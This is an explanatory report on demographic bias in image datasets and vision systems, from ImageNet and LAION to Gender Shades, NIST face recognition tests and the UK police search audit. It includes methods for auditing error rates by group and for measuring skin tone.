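Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection for testing face recognition, has 13,233 photos of 5,749 people. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, wanted the variety of everyday photos, which collections made in laboratories lacked. They started with pictures from news articles on the web, so the collection mostly shows people who make the news. Five people account for 8.6% of the photos. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, cite an estimate that the collection is 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Its makers now warn on the *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home* page that the collection has no babies, very few children, relatively few women, and few or no people of many ethnicities.

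Automatic face detection added to the skew from news coverage. Huang and colleagues kept only the faces that a detector had found, which left few side views and few faces seen from above or below. A detector that works less well on dark skin would also make dark-skinned people rarer in the collection. Suppose 20% of the faces in a pool of pictures are dark-skinned, and the detector finds 80% of those but 95% of the others. Dark-skinned faces then make up only about 17% of the finished collection. The missed pictures are probably the dim or awkward ones that would be most useful for training a classifier.

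Collections of objects usually start from a list of words instead. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, describe how this worked for ImageNet:

1. The makers took English nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that groups synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, with "coffee table" under "table".
2. They entered each noun into several image search engines, and also translated it into several other languages.
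3. Only about 10% of search results showed the right thing, so they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the correct ones. A picture went into the collection if enough workers agreed on it.

The result was 14,197,122 pictures of 21,841 concepts. Nothing in this procedure controlled where the pictures came from. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) found that about 45% of the ImageNet pictures whose country of origin they could identify came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. For Open Images, the figures were 32%, 1% and 2%. Yet more than a third of the world's people live in China or India. The researchers could place only about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and a smaller share of ImageNet, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the unplaced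 pictures would have to be very different to reverse the pattern.

To see whether this mattered, Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A network trained on ImageNet often labelled these men "chain mail", a kind of armour. One reason may be that the network had few suitable labels to choose from. Most networks train on a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which are kinds of people: bridegroom, scuba diver and baseball player. In every picture the researchers checked, the network had relied mainly on the man's face, rather than on clothes it might have mistaken for armour. For some other categories, the network did about equally well on pictures from different countries.

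Photography had a similar problem long before image classifiers existed. For decades, photo laboratories adjusted their colour prints to match a Shirley card, a reference picture of a light-skinned model, and dark skin often came out with little detail. Buolamwini and Gebru say that default camera settings also suit lighter skin, citing 2009 research by the media scholar Lorna Roth.

### Insults from a dictionary

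The full ImageNet has 2,832 categories of people, which contain about 8% of its pictures. The category names come from WordNet, which, like any large dictionary, contains offensive words. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen describe a photo of a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern, slut" and a photo of a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic". In 2009, ImageNet's makers removed the words that WordNet marked as offensive, but many others remained.

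Yang and colleagues, who included some of ImageNet's original creators, later asked twelve graduate students to review every category of people. The students flagged 1,593 categories, more than half. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 of these were offensive in any context, and the other 1,155 could offend in some contexts. The second group includes labels for a person's religion or sexual orientation. The flagged categories contained 600,040 pictures.

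Many of the remaining 1,239 labels were inoffensive but impossible to apply from a photo. Yang and colleagues judged that only 158 described something visible. Nobody can tell from a photo whether a person is a philanthropist. A worker who has to decide will probably fall back on a stereotype, such as an older man in an expensive suit, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn the same stereotype.

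ImageNet's makers stopped offering the full collection for download in January 2019 and said they would remove the offensive categories. The damage was probably limited, because the popular subset of 1,000 categories contained none of them. But researchers had been able to download the full collection for years, and the makers could not recall those copies.

### Soap in Nepal and soap in Britain

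The country a picture comes from affects how well a classifier recognises ordinary objects, not just people. DeVries, Misra and colleagues at Facebook tested this in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) using Dollar Street, a collection of photos of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. The collection also records each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. The researchers ran 20,455 photos of 117 kinds of item through commercial systems from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and a sixth system trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the item.

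One photo showed soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month. All six systems labelled it as food. Microsoft's labels included cheese, bread, cake and sandwich, and IBM's included turmeric. For a photo of soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, Microsoft's labels included toilet and sink, and IBM's included soap dispenser.

Across the collection, accuracy was about 10% lower for photos from homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those from homes with incomes over $3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for photos from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for photos from the United States. Income seems to matter within a country too. Among the 2,221 photos from India, the systems tended to do better on those from richer homes.

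DeVries and colleagues give two main reasons why classifiers do worse on items from poorer homes. Some items look different there, and others appear in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares items from poor and rich homes. Nappies and radios differed most in features such as colour and shape, while kitchen sinks differed in shape, photo angle and background. A classifier that relies on the background to identify an object would do badly when the background differs, even if the object looked the same.

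Part of the gap comes from the way Dollar Street labels its photos. It sometimes names an item by its use, so "refrigerator" in a poor home can mean a pot for keeping things cool. A system that answers "pot" is then marked wrong, though most people would accept the answer. Also, the people who judged the answers all lived in the United States, but DeVries and colleagues thought this made very little difference.

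"Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?" attributes much of the accuracy gap between richer and poorer countries to the training data, particularly the use of English words to find pictures. Searching the photo site Flickr for "wedding" in English and then in Hindi gave very different results. Translating the search terms, as ImageNet's makers did, helps only if the original list has the right words. A list of English nouns leaves out clothes, dishes and festivals that have no English name.

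### Captions instead of annotators

Paying people to check every picture limits how large a collection can grow. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained without this cost, using 400 million pictures and the text that accompanied them online. In each training step, CLIP receives 32,768 pictures and their texts and is trained to match each picture with its own text. It turns every picture and text into a list of numbers and measures how similar the lists are.

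Anyone can then use CLIP as a classifier by writing labels, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". CLIP assigns the label whose numbers are most similar to the picture's. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, matching a well-known network trained on all of them. This is strong evidence that a huge, unchecked collection can replace a smaller, checked one for recognising common objects.

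English still shaped the collection. OpenAI searched for pictures whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, most of them words that appear at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. It took no more than 20,000 pictures per term, which kept common words from crowding out rare ones. The limit did not make the people in the pictures more representative, because all 20,000 pictures for "wedding" could still show American weddings.

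OpenAI's researchers also tested CLIP for the kind of error that Google Photos had made in 2015. They used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection that Kärkkäinen and Joo built from Flickr photos and balanced across seven racial groups. CLIP had to choose between 14 labels that combined a race and a sex, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, report the results for each group:

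| Group | Non-human label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the pictures overall, but to about three times that share of the pictures of Black people. Six years after the Google Photos error, a model trained on far more pictures than any checked collection contained could still make the same kind of mistake. CLIP gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian people, so a general lack of data on Black people would not explain both patterns.

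The errors also depended on which labels the researchers offered. CLIP gave 35.0% of the children aged three to nine a non-human or crime-related label. Adding the label "child" cut this to 4.3% without any change to the model. Probably none of the original labels fitted a small child well, so the model could easily assign a bad one. For people in their thirties, the figure barely changed, from 13.9% to 13.4%. A developer's choice of labels can therefore cause or prevent many offensive errors.

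A more conventional test would not have revealed the problem, because CLIP was more than 95% accurate for every racial group when it only had to say whether a FairFace picture showed a man or a woman.

### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

More data should help when a group is merely rare. If 1% of pictures come from some country, and a collection grows from 400 million to 2 billion pictures with the same mix, the number from that country grows from 4 million to 20 million. Under the scaling law that Rolf and colleagues fitted to animal photos, five times as many examples would cut the error rate by about half. But if one in every thousand captions about some group is an insult, that proportion will stay the same in the larger collection. With more examples, the model estimates more accurately what websites write about people, including the prejudice.

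OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders have studied LAION instead, a family of public collections. LAION's makers took pictures and their descriptions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs and LAION-2B-en about 2 billion, all with English text. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compares the text in the two collections. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one, according to the Mozilla Foundation, where the lead researcher, Abeba Birhane, was a fellow.

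In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) then tested models trained on each collection. They used 597 photos from the Chicago Face Database, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each photo, the models chose between "human being" and the seven offensive labels from OpenAI's test. The table shows how often three types of model chose "criminal" for men. The first two models have about 150 million parameters each, and the third about 428 million.

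| Model | Training pairs | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 400 million | 89% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| ViT-B-16 | 2 billion | 49% | 38% | 27% | 10% |
| ViT-B-32 | 400 million | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| ViT-B-32 | 2 billion | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-L-14 | 400 million | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 2 billion | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

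After training on more data, the two smaller models chose the label less often for every group of men, while the large model chose it much more often. The smaller models also chose "human being" more often for every group of men and women. Birhane and colleagues conclude that larger datasets make racist stereotypes worse, but their own results for the smaller models are the best evidence against such a broad claim.

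But a model's overall rate can fall without the model becoming fairer. In ViT-B-32, the gap between Black and White men grew from 10 to 46 percentage points because the larger collection lowered the rate much more for White men. In ViT-B-16, the gap hardly changed.

The large model's use of "criminal" for Black men rose by about 63 points in the researchers' summary of all eight labels, but its use of "suspicious person" fell by 65. The changes for Latino and White men were nearly the same. For these men, the model mostly replaced one insult with a harsher one, and it had rarely called them human beings before. The change was clearer for some other groups, with the model choosing "human being" 56 points less often for White women and 50 points more often for Asian men.

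Such large swings can come from small differences in similarity, because the test multiplies each similarity by 100 before the softmax formula turns the results into probabilities. If a photo's similarity is 0.25 to "a photo of a human being" and 0.27 to "a photo of a criminal", the multiplied scores differ by 2. With only those two labels, "criminal" would get a probability of 88%. A slight shift in what a model has learned can therefore change its answer for most of the photos at once.

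Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or wording could easily reverse their results. They also could not control for every difference between the models, such as how many times each had gone through its training data. The finding for large models comes from a single type, ViT-L-14. It shows that scale can fail to remove an offensive association, but not that scale generally strengthens one.

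Results were more encouraging for the labels closest to the 2015 error. The models almost never chose "gorilla" or another non-human label, whichever collection they had learned from. In ViT-B-32, ape labels fell by one or two percentage points for Black men, Black women and Latina women when the training data grew. But the test photos were clear studio portraits. FairFace contains ordinary photos, which are harder to classify, but even those were not selected to match the dim lighting of the concert photos that Google's app mislabelled.

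Other tests of the LAION models mostly support the pessimistic view. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs doubled the models' gender skew and increased their racial skew. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on more data reproduced subtler versions of the biases in people's snap judgements of strangers' faces. That is what one would expect if a model trained on a larger dataset mainly learns more precisely what people write.

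### What the filters remove

Web collections are always a selection of what is on the web. LAION's makers used CLIP to score how well each description matched its picture, and discarded pairs below a threshold. The threshold was 0.30 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for the later release that includes LAION-2B-en. Because the larger collection was also filtered less strictly, Birhane and colleagues' comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of filtering.

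This kind of filter checks only whether the text fits the picture, so offensive text can pass. It may also pass on CLIP's own errors. If CLIP rates a Black man's photo as unusually similar to the word "gorilla", a racist caption will score higher and be more likely to survive. The filter may also reject a correct caption for soap in Nepal because CLIP misclassifies the picture as food. Stricter filtering could then remove the pictures that would have corrected the mistake.

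Filtering by language removes even more. OpenAI filtered YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr items, to keep only pictures with natural English titles or descriptions, and about 15 million remained. Language was not the only reason for the loss, since some of the discarded items had useless titles, such as automatic file names.

Work at Google provides the strongest case for larger and less filtered data. Angéline Pouget and colleagues reported in 2024 that keeping only English text made vision-language models worse at recognising things from poorer households and from other cultures. Tests such as ImageNet did not reveal this loss, and models trained on the filtered data could even score higher on them. Training first on unfiltered data in many languages and then on English improved the models' knowledge of other cultures without lowering their scores on the usual tests. In 2025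 Xiao Wang and colleagues trained models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs. The extra data did little to improve scores on many standard Western tests but helped more on tests of cultural diversity. Wang and colleagues also warned that common quality filters can reduce the cultural diversity of the data.

These results are compatible with Birhane and colleagues' because they concern a different kind of error. If a model labels soap as food, its training data probably included too few pictures of such soap, and a larger collection in more languages will contain more of them. A model that labels a man in a grey T-shirt "criminal" was trained on plenty of pictures of men in T-shirts, but it learned the mistake from the words that websites attach to people who look like him.

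### Audits of newer models

Audits of more recent vision-language models still mostly cover those that outsiders can download. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025), which tests for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, covers five such models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. These are much smaller than the leading commercial models of late 2026. In Birhane and colleagues' test, the direction of the effect depended on model size, so results from small models are a poor guide to large ones.

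The commercial models are harder to test because companies train them to refuse many questions about the people in a photo. A model that refuses to answer whether a man looks like a criminal may still associate his face with the word, which could affect its other answers. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement users see comes from better data and how much from refusals. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure bias that does not depend on these safeguards.

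Without the training data, an auditor can find an offensive error but cannot easily trace it to a shortage of pictures, a hostile caption or a filter. LAION's critics could compare its captions with its models' errors only because its makers had published both the captions and the models. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their training sets.

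## How are errors found that overall accuracy hides?

Testers find these errors by measuring the error rate separately for each group, with enough pictures of every group to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose a system is right on 98.5% of the pictures of a group that makes up 95% of the test set, and on 68.5% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98.5% + 0.05 × 68.5% = 97%. The error rate is 21 times as high for the smaller group, but a developer who looks only at overall accuracy has no reason to suspect it.

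### The steps of an audit

An audit is a test that reports a system's errors separately for each group. A careful audit has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses the groups before seeing any results.
2. The auditor gathers test pictures that the system did not train on, with similar numbers and similar photographic conditions for each group.
3. The auditor fixes the threshold at the value the system uses in practice.
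4. The auditor counts misses and false alarms separately, for each group and for combinations of groups, such as dark-skinned women.
5. The auditor gives a margin of error for each rate.

Measuring error rates by gender and skin tone separately can hide differences that appear when the two are combined. Suppose a system fails on 20 of 100 dark-skinned women and 20 of 100 light-skinned men, but on none of 100 dark-skinned men or 100 light-skinned women. The error rate is 10% for women, men, dark-skinned people and light-skinned people, even though it is 20% for two of the four groups and zero for the other two.

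The threshold has to be the same for everyone because most face recognition systems have only one and cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticise academic studies that compare groups' miss rates at equal false alarm rates. This comparison requires a stricter threshold for any group with many false alarms, which removes the excess false alarms from the results and makes the miss rates differ from those users would experience.

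The margin of error depends on the number of test pictures. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* pictures wrong, the true error rate probably lies within

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where "probably" means that the method gives a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. This formula breaks down when the system makes no errors, because the margin becomes zero. A tester can instead ask how high the true rate could be without making a perfect score very unlikely. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of no errors in 30 pictures is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A perfect score on 30 pictures is therefore compatible with a true error rate of almost 10%. With 300 pictures the limit falls to about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3/n.

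Dividing a test set by several traits at once can leave few pictures in each group. If an auditor divides 1,000 pictures by two sexes, six skin types and four age bands, the 48 groups have an average of about 21 pictures each. Making many comparisons also produces false findings. An auditor who compares 20 pairs of groups on which the classifier is equally accurate, using the usual 5% significance level, should expect about one pair to show a significant difference by chance.

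### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets had too few dark-skinned women, so they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from free-to-use official photos of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), all with parliaments that ranked high for their share of women.

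Three annotators labelled each person's sex and Fitzpatrick skin type, and a dermatologist gave the definitive skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", partly because a rater judging from a photo can easily be off by one type. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

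In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows the percentage of each group that each service got wrong.

| | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

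(The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of a service's "female" answers that were wrong. But the totals add up only if the figures are the share of each group that the service mislabelled.)

Chance cannot explain these gaps. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%, and because the benchmark has about 270 of them, the margin runs from roughly 16% to 26%. Its perfect score on about 385 lighter-skinned men is compatible with a true error rate of at most 0.8%. Darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors. Face++ did very well on darker-skinned men but badly on darker-skinned women, which shows why results should be broken down by skin type and gender together. Only IBM's service reported confidence scores, which were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but often lower for darker-skinned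 women.

Differences in photo quality could partly explain the gap in error rates, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and those from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African politicians, whose photos were consistent and of comparable resolution. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ mislabelled 36.0% of those women and IBM 33.1%, while neither was wrong on more than 6% of any other group. These results are good evidence that photo quality wasn't the main cause of the gap, although the South African sample has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a perfect score on 27 people is compatible with a true error rate of about 10%.

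The audit is weaker evidence that skin colour itself caused the errors. The darker-skinned politicians were nearly all African and most of the lighter-skinned ones were European, so the groups also differed in hairstyles, dress and face shape. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge this, and suggest that darker skin may go along with facial features or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. They also accept that dividing people into two sexes and two skin categories is crude. They argue that using formal portraits favoured the companies, since everyday photos would probably have produced more errors. All three companies reduced their errors on darker-skinned women within about a year.

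### Labelling a face and matching two faces

*Gender Shades* tested programs that label faces as "male" or "female". Grother and colleagues object that it did not test face recognition, although news reports often cited it as evidence that face recognition fails on Black women. A labeling program chooses among fixed answers and needs only one photo. A face recognition program turns each photo into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches the threshold, the program treats the photos as showing the same person, who was usually not in its training data.

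The objection applies to the news reports but not to the paper, which proposes separate tests of face recognition as future work. A gap in one task is a reason to look for a gap in the other, but the gaps can differ in size and even in direction. The US standards institute NIST tests both kinds of program. Its 2026 results for age estimation, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, give separate average errors for men and women from several regions.

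Face recognition programs can verify a person by comparing two photos, as when a phone checks its owner's face, or identify a person by comparing one photo with a gallery, as when police search for a suspect. A miss occurs when the program fails to match two photos of the same person, and a false alarm occurs when it matches photos of two different people. Who is harmed by each error depends on how the program is used. A miss may lock a woman out of her phone until she tries again, but it may help a person who applies for a visa under a false name. A false alarm in a police search can make an innocent person a suspect.

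### NIST's tests of face recognition

Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US government records: police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels, so the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in for the other photos and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

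False alarm rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while miss rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In good-quality application photos, false alarms were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. They were also more common for women than men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. Several programs developed in China had low false alarm rates on East Asian faces, which suggests the training data matters.

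Differences in miss rates between groups depended on the type of photo. In mugshots, which use a standard setup, Black and white people had the lowest miss rates. In the lower-quality border photos, miss rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. An auditor who had used only mugshots would not have found that gap.

Some highly accurate search programs had no detectable gap in false alarms. NIST (2019) reported that the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate. An average over all 189 programs is therefore a poor guide to any one product, and Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their own system on their own pictures.

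In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, a trade group, argues that one group's error rate can be many times another's and still be tiny. In one of NIST's examples, the false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men but still one in a thousand. The argument is fair for unlocking phones, where the program makes one comparison, but much weaker for searches. If a program compares a Black woman's photo with those of 1,000 other Black women at that rate, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For a white man compared with 1,000 other white men at a rate of 0.01%, it is about 10%. Operators use stricter thresholds for large galleries, which lowers both figures, and some search programs do not work as a series of separate comparisons.

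NIST has continued these tests. Its *FRTE Demographics*, whose tables date from March 2025, reports each verification program's best and worst false match rates across ten combinations of region and sex, each divided into five age groups. It also summarizes the variation in single figures, such as the worst group's rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have rates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1% and 1.6%, the geometric mean is 0.2% and the result is 8. These figures make programs easy to rank, but a program with tiny error rates for every group can still score badly.

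For searches, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test with 858,098 search photos and a gallery of about 350,000 people. In its example, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false alarms per search as Eastern European women, and West African women had about 19 times as many. Some of this difference comes from the make-up of the gallery, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mostly within a group and in proportion to its size, adjusting for group size changes the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women, which would mean that the program's difficulty with these two groups was much more similar than the unadjusted ratios suggest.

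Large gaps in accuracy between groups persisted in 2026. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a June talk, highlighted a result with false matches in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. He also showed that leading programs can find a person in a gallery of 12 million from old, shadowed or sharply angled photos. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) likewise concludes that rising accuracy has not removed the gaps. It reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches, mostly of Black people. Police procedure also contributed to these arrests. One man spent 17 months in custody after a match to a grainy picture of a partly hidden face, with no other supporting evidence.

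### The British police search

British police forces use Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5 to search the Police National Database for suspects. The National Physical Laboratory tested this program for the Home office, the British interior ministry, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photos of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The gallery that the program searched contained about 180,000 police custody photos, with about 30,000 of each sex from each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and white).

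Without a threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. This result does not prove that the program was fair. Without a threshold, the program always returns a list of candidates, so a search for someone who is not in the gallery always returns innocent people. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery and counted how often any candidate passed each of five thresholds.

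| Threshold | Misses, everyone | False alarms, everyone | False alarms, Black women | False alarms, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

The threshold determined which type of error differed most between groups. At 0.90 there were no false alarms, but the program missed 13.1% of Black people, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people. At 0.80 misses were rare for everyone, but the false alarm rate was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so almost all the false alarms for Black people involved women. As in *Gender Shades*, counting errors by ethnicity alone would have hidden this difference between men and women.

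The margin of error is wider than the number of searches suggests. The National Physical Laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for the 9.9% rate, so the true rate could be from about 5% to 15%. If the roughly 590 searches for Black women had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. But those searches used photos of only 60 women, and searches for the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so an audit needs many people as well as many photos.

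False alarms put people in the gallery at risk, and that risk depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who the top candidate would be in searches for people who were not in the gallery, at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of the false candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, the share fell to 9% for Black women and rose to 29% for white men. The shares changed because far more of the searches would be for white men, not because the program was fairer.

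The test may understate the number of false alarms in real searches, because a larger gallery offers more chances of a false match. The police gallery has more than 19 million photos, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That is about 100 times as many as the test gallery. Real galleries also do not have equal numbers from each group, so the gap between groups could be larger or smaller than in the test.

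Liberty Investigates also reports that officials had known about the bias for more than a year, and that police forces had successfully argued against a measure to reduce it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. In its December 2025 *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, the ICO, the UK data regulator, called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. The tested software dates from 2020, and Cognitec has since released several newer versions, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

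The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. That result is more reassuring if the test was large. At a threshold of 0.85, the old program had a false alarm rate of 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people, and the laboratory judged that variation too small to be statistically significant.

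### Measuring skin tone

An auditor has to measure skin tone before comparing results across it, and every common method has faults. The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how it reacts to sun, which raters have to guess from a photo, and it is coarse for darker skin. In 2021 John Howard and colleagues compared self-reported Fitzpatrick types with instrument readings of skin colour and found that the types were a poor guide to actual tone.

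The Monk scale has ten shades and divides darker skin more finely. Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed it, and Google released it for general use in 2022. Annotators compare a person with printed or on-screen colours, so they do not have to guess how the person tans. In 2023, Candice Schumann and colleagues at Google found that trained annotators could come close to an expert's ratings, but that annotators from different parts of the world chose systematically different shades. They recommended using several annotators from different regions for each picture.

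Software can avoid human judgement by calculating skin tone from the pixels. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L − 50) / b)

where L is the lightness of the skin, from 0 to 100, and b is how yellow it is. A larger angle means lighter skin. The calculation always gives the same answer for the same picture, but not for the same person. If a cheek has L = 70 and b = 20 in a bright photo, the angle is 45°, which counts as "light". If a dimmer photo lowers L to 55, the angle is 14°, which counts as "tan". Howard and colleagues found that estimates from ordinary photos varied with the camera and the conditions. When Matthew Groh and colleagues compared methods on skin-disease pictures in 2022, the pixel method agreed with dermatologists less well than the dermatologists agreed with one another, while groups of non-experts did about as well as the dermatologists.

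A scale from light to dark also doesn't measure hue, which can differ between two people with equally light skin. In 2023, William Thong and colleagues at Sony AI proposed that auditors record both how light skin is and whether it is more red or more yellow.

Errors in these labels can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of light-skinned people and 20% of dark-skinned people, and the test has equal numbers of each. If raters put a random 10% of each group in the wrong category, the measured error rates become 3.8% and 18.2%, and the measured gap is about 14 percentage points instead of 18. Labeling errors that are not random can distort the results more. If raters tend to label people in dim photos as dark-skinned, the audit will partly measure the effect of poor light.

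Auditors cannot tell from a skin scale alone whether skin tone is the right thing to measure. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Black and white people can also differ in facial structure, and that researchers do not know which differences cause the errors. An auditor might record both skin tone and ancestry, and see which predicts the errors better.

### FHIBE: photos with consent

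Most test sets contain people who never agreed to be in them. Participants in Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. Alice Xiang and colleagues described the benchmark in *Nature* in November 2025. It has 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so annotators did not have to guess these from appearance. The benchmark also records skin tone, hairstyle, lighting, camera and the position of body parts. An auditor can therefore use the same photos to test models on face detection, face verification and several other tasks, and look for conditions associated with errors.

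Xiang and colleagues found that no existing model treated all groups equally in every task, and that the group a model did worst on varied with the model and the task. Some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her", and the researchers used the detailed labels to link this to the greater variety of hairstyles among them. Comparing accuracy by gender alone would have revealed the gap but not its link to hairstyle. They also tested BLIP-2, a vision-language model, by asking it about the people in the photos. Even neutral questions about a person's job sometimes produced stereotyped answers, such as describing the person as a sex worker or a drug dealer, and these answers were more common for people with certain pronouns and ancestries.

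Collecting images with consent is expensive, and FHIBE is small by the standards of the field. It has about 24 people per country on average, so its results for a single country, or for a narrow combination of age, ancestry and gender, have wide margins of error. Its participants also knew they were contributing to a test set, and their photos may be clearer than those in a typical phone library.

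### Searching for failures without group labels

Many test sets have no labels for skin tone, lighting or hairstyle, and auditors cannot think of every group in advance. Researchers have therefore written programs that search for groups of pictures that a classifier often gets wrong. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues published in 2022, is a typical example. It first uses a vision-language model, such as CLIP, to measure how similar the test pictures are to one another. It then looks for clusters of similar pictures on which the classifier makes unusually many errors. Finally, it finds a phrase that matches the pictures in each cluster, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest".

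These searches help, but they miss many failures. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 subsets where they already knew a model was failing. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. People can also misread the results. In a 2023 study, Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 users clusters from two such programs and asked them to guess why an object detector was failing. The clusters helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but users had trouble turning them into correct explanations.

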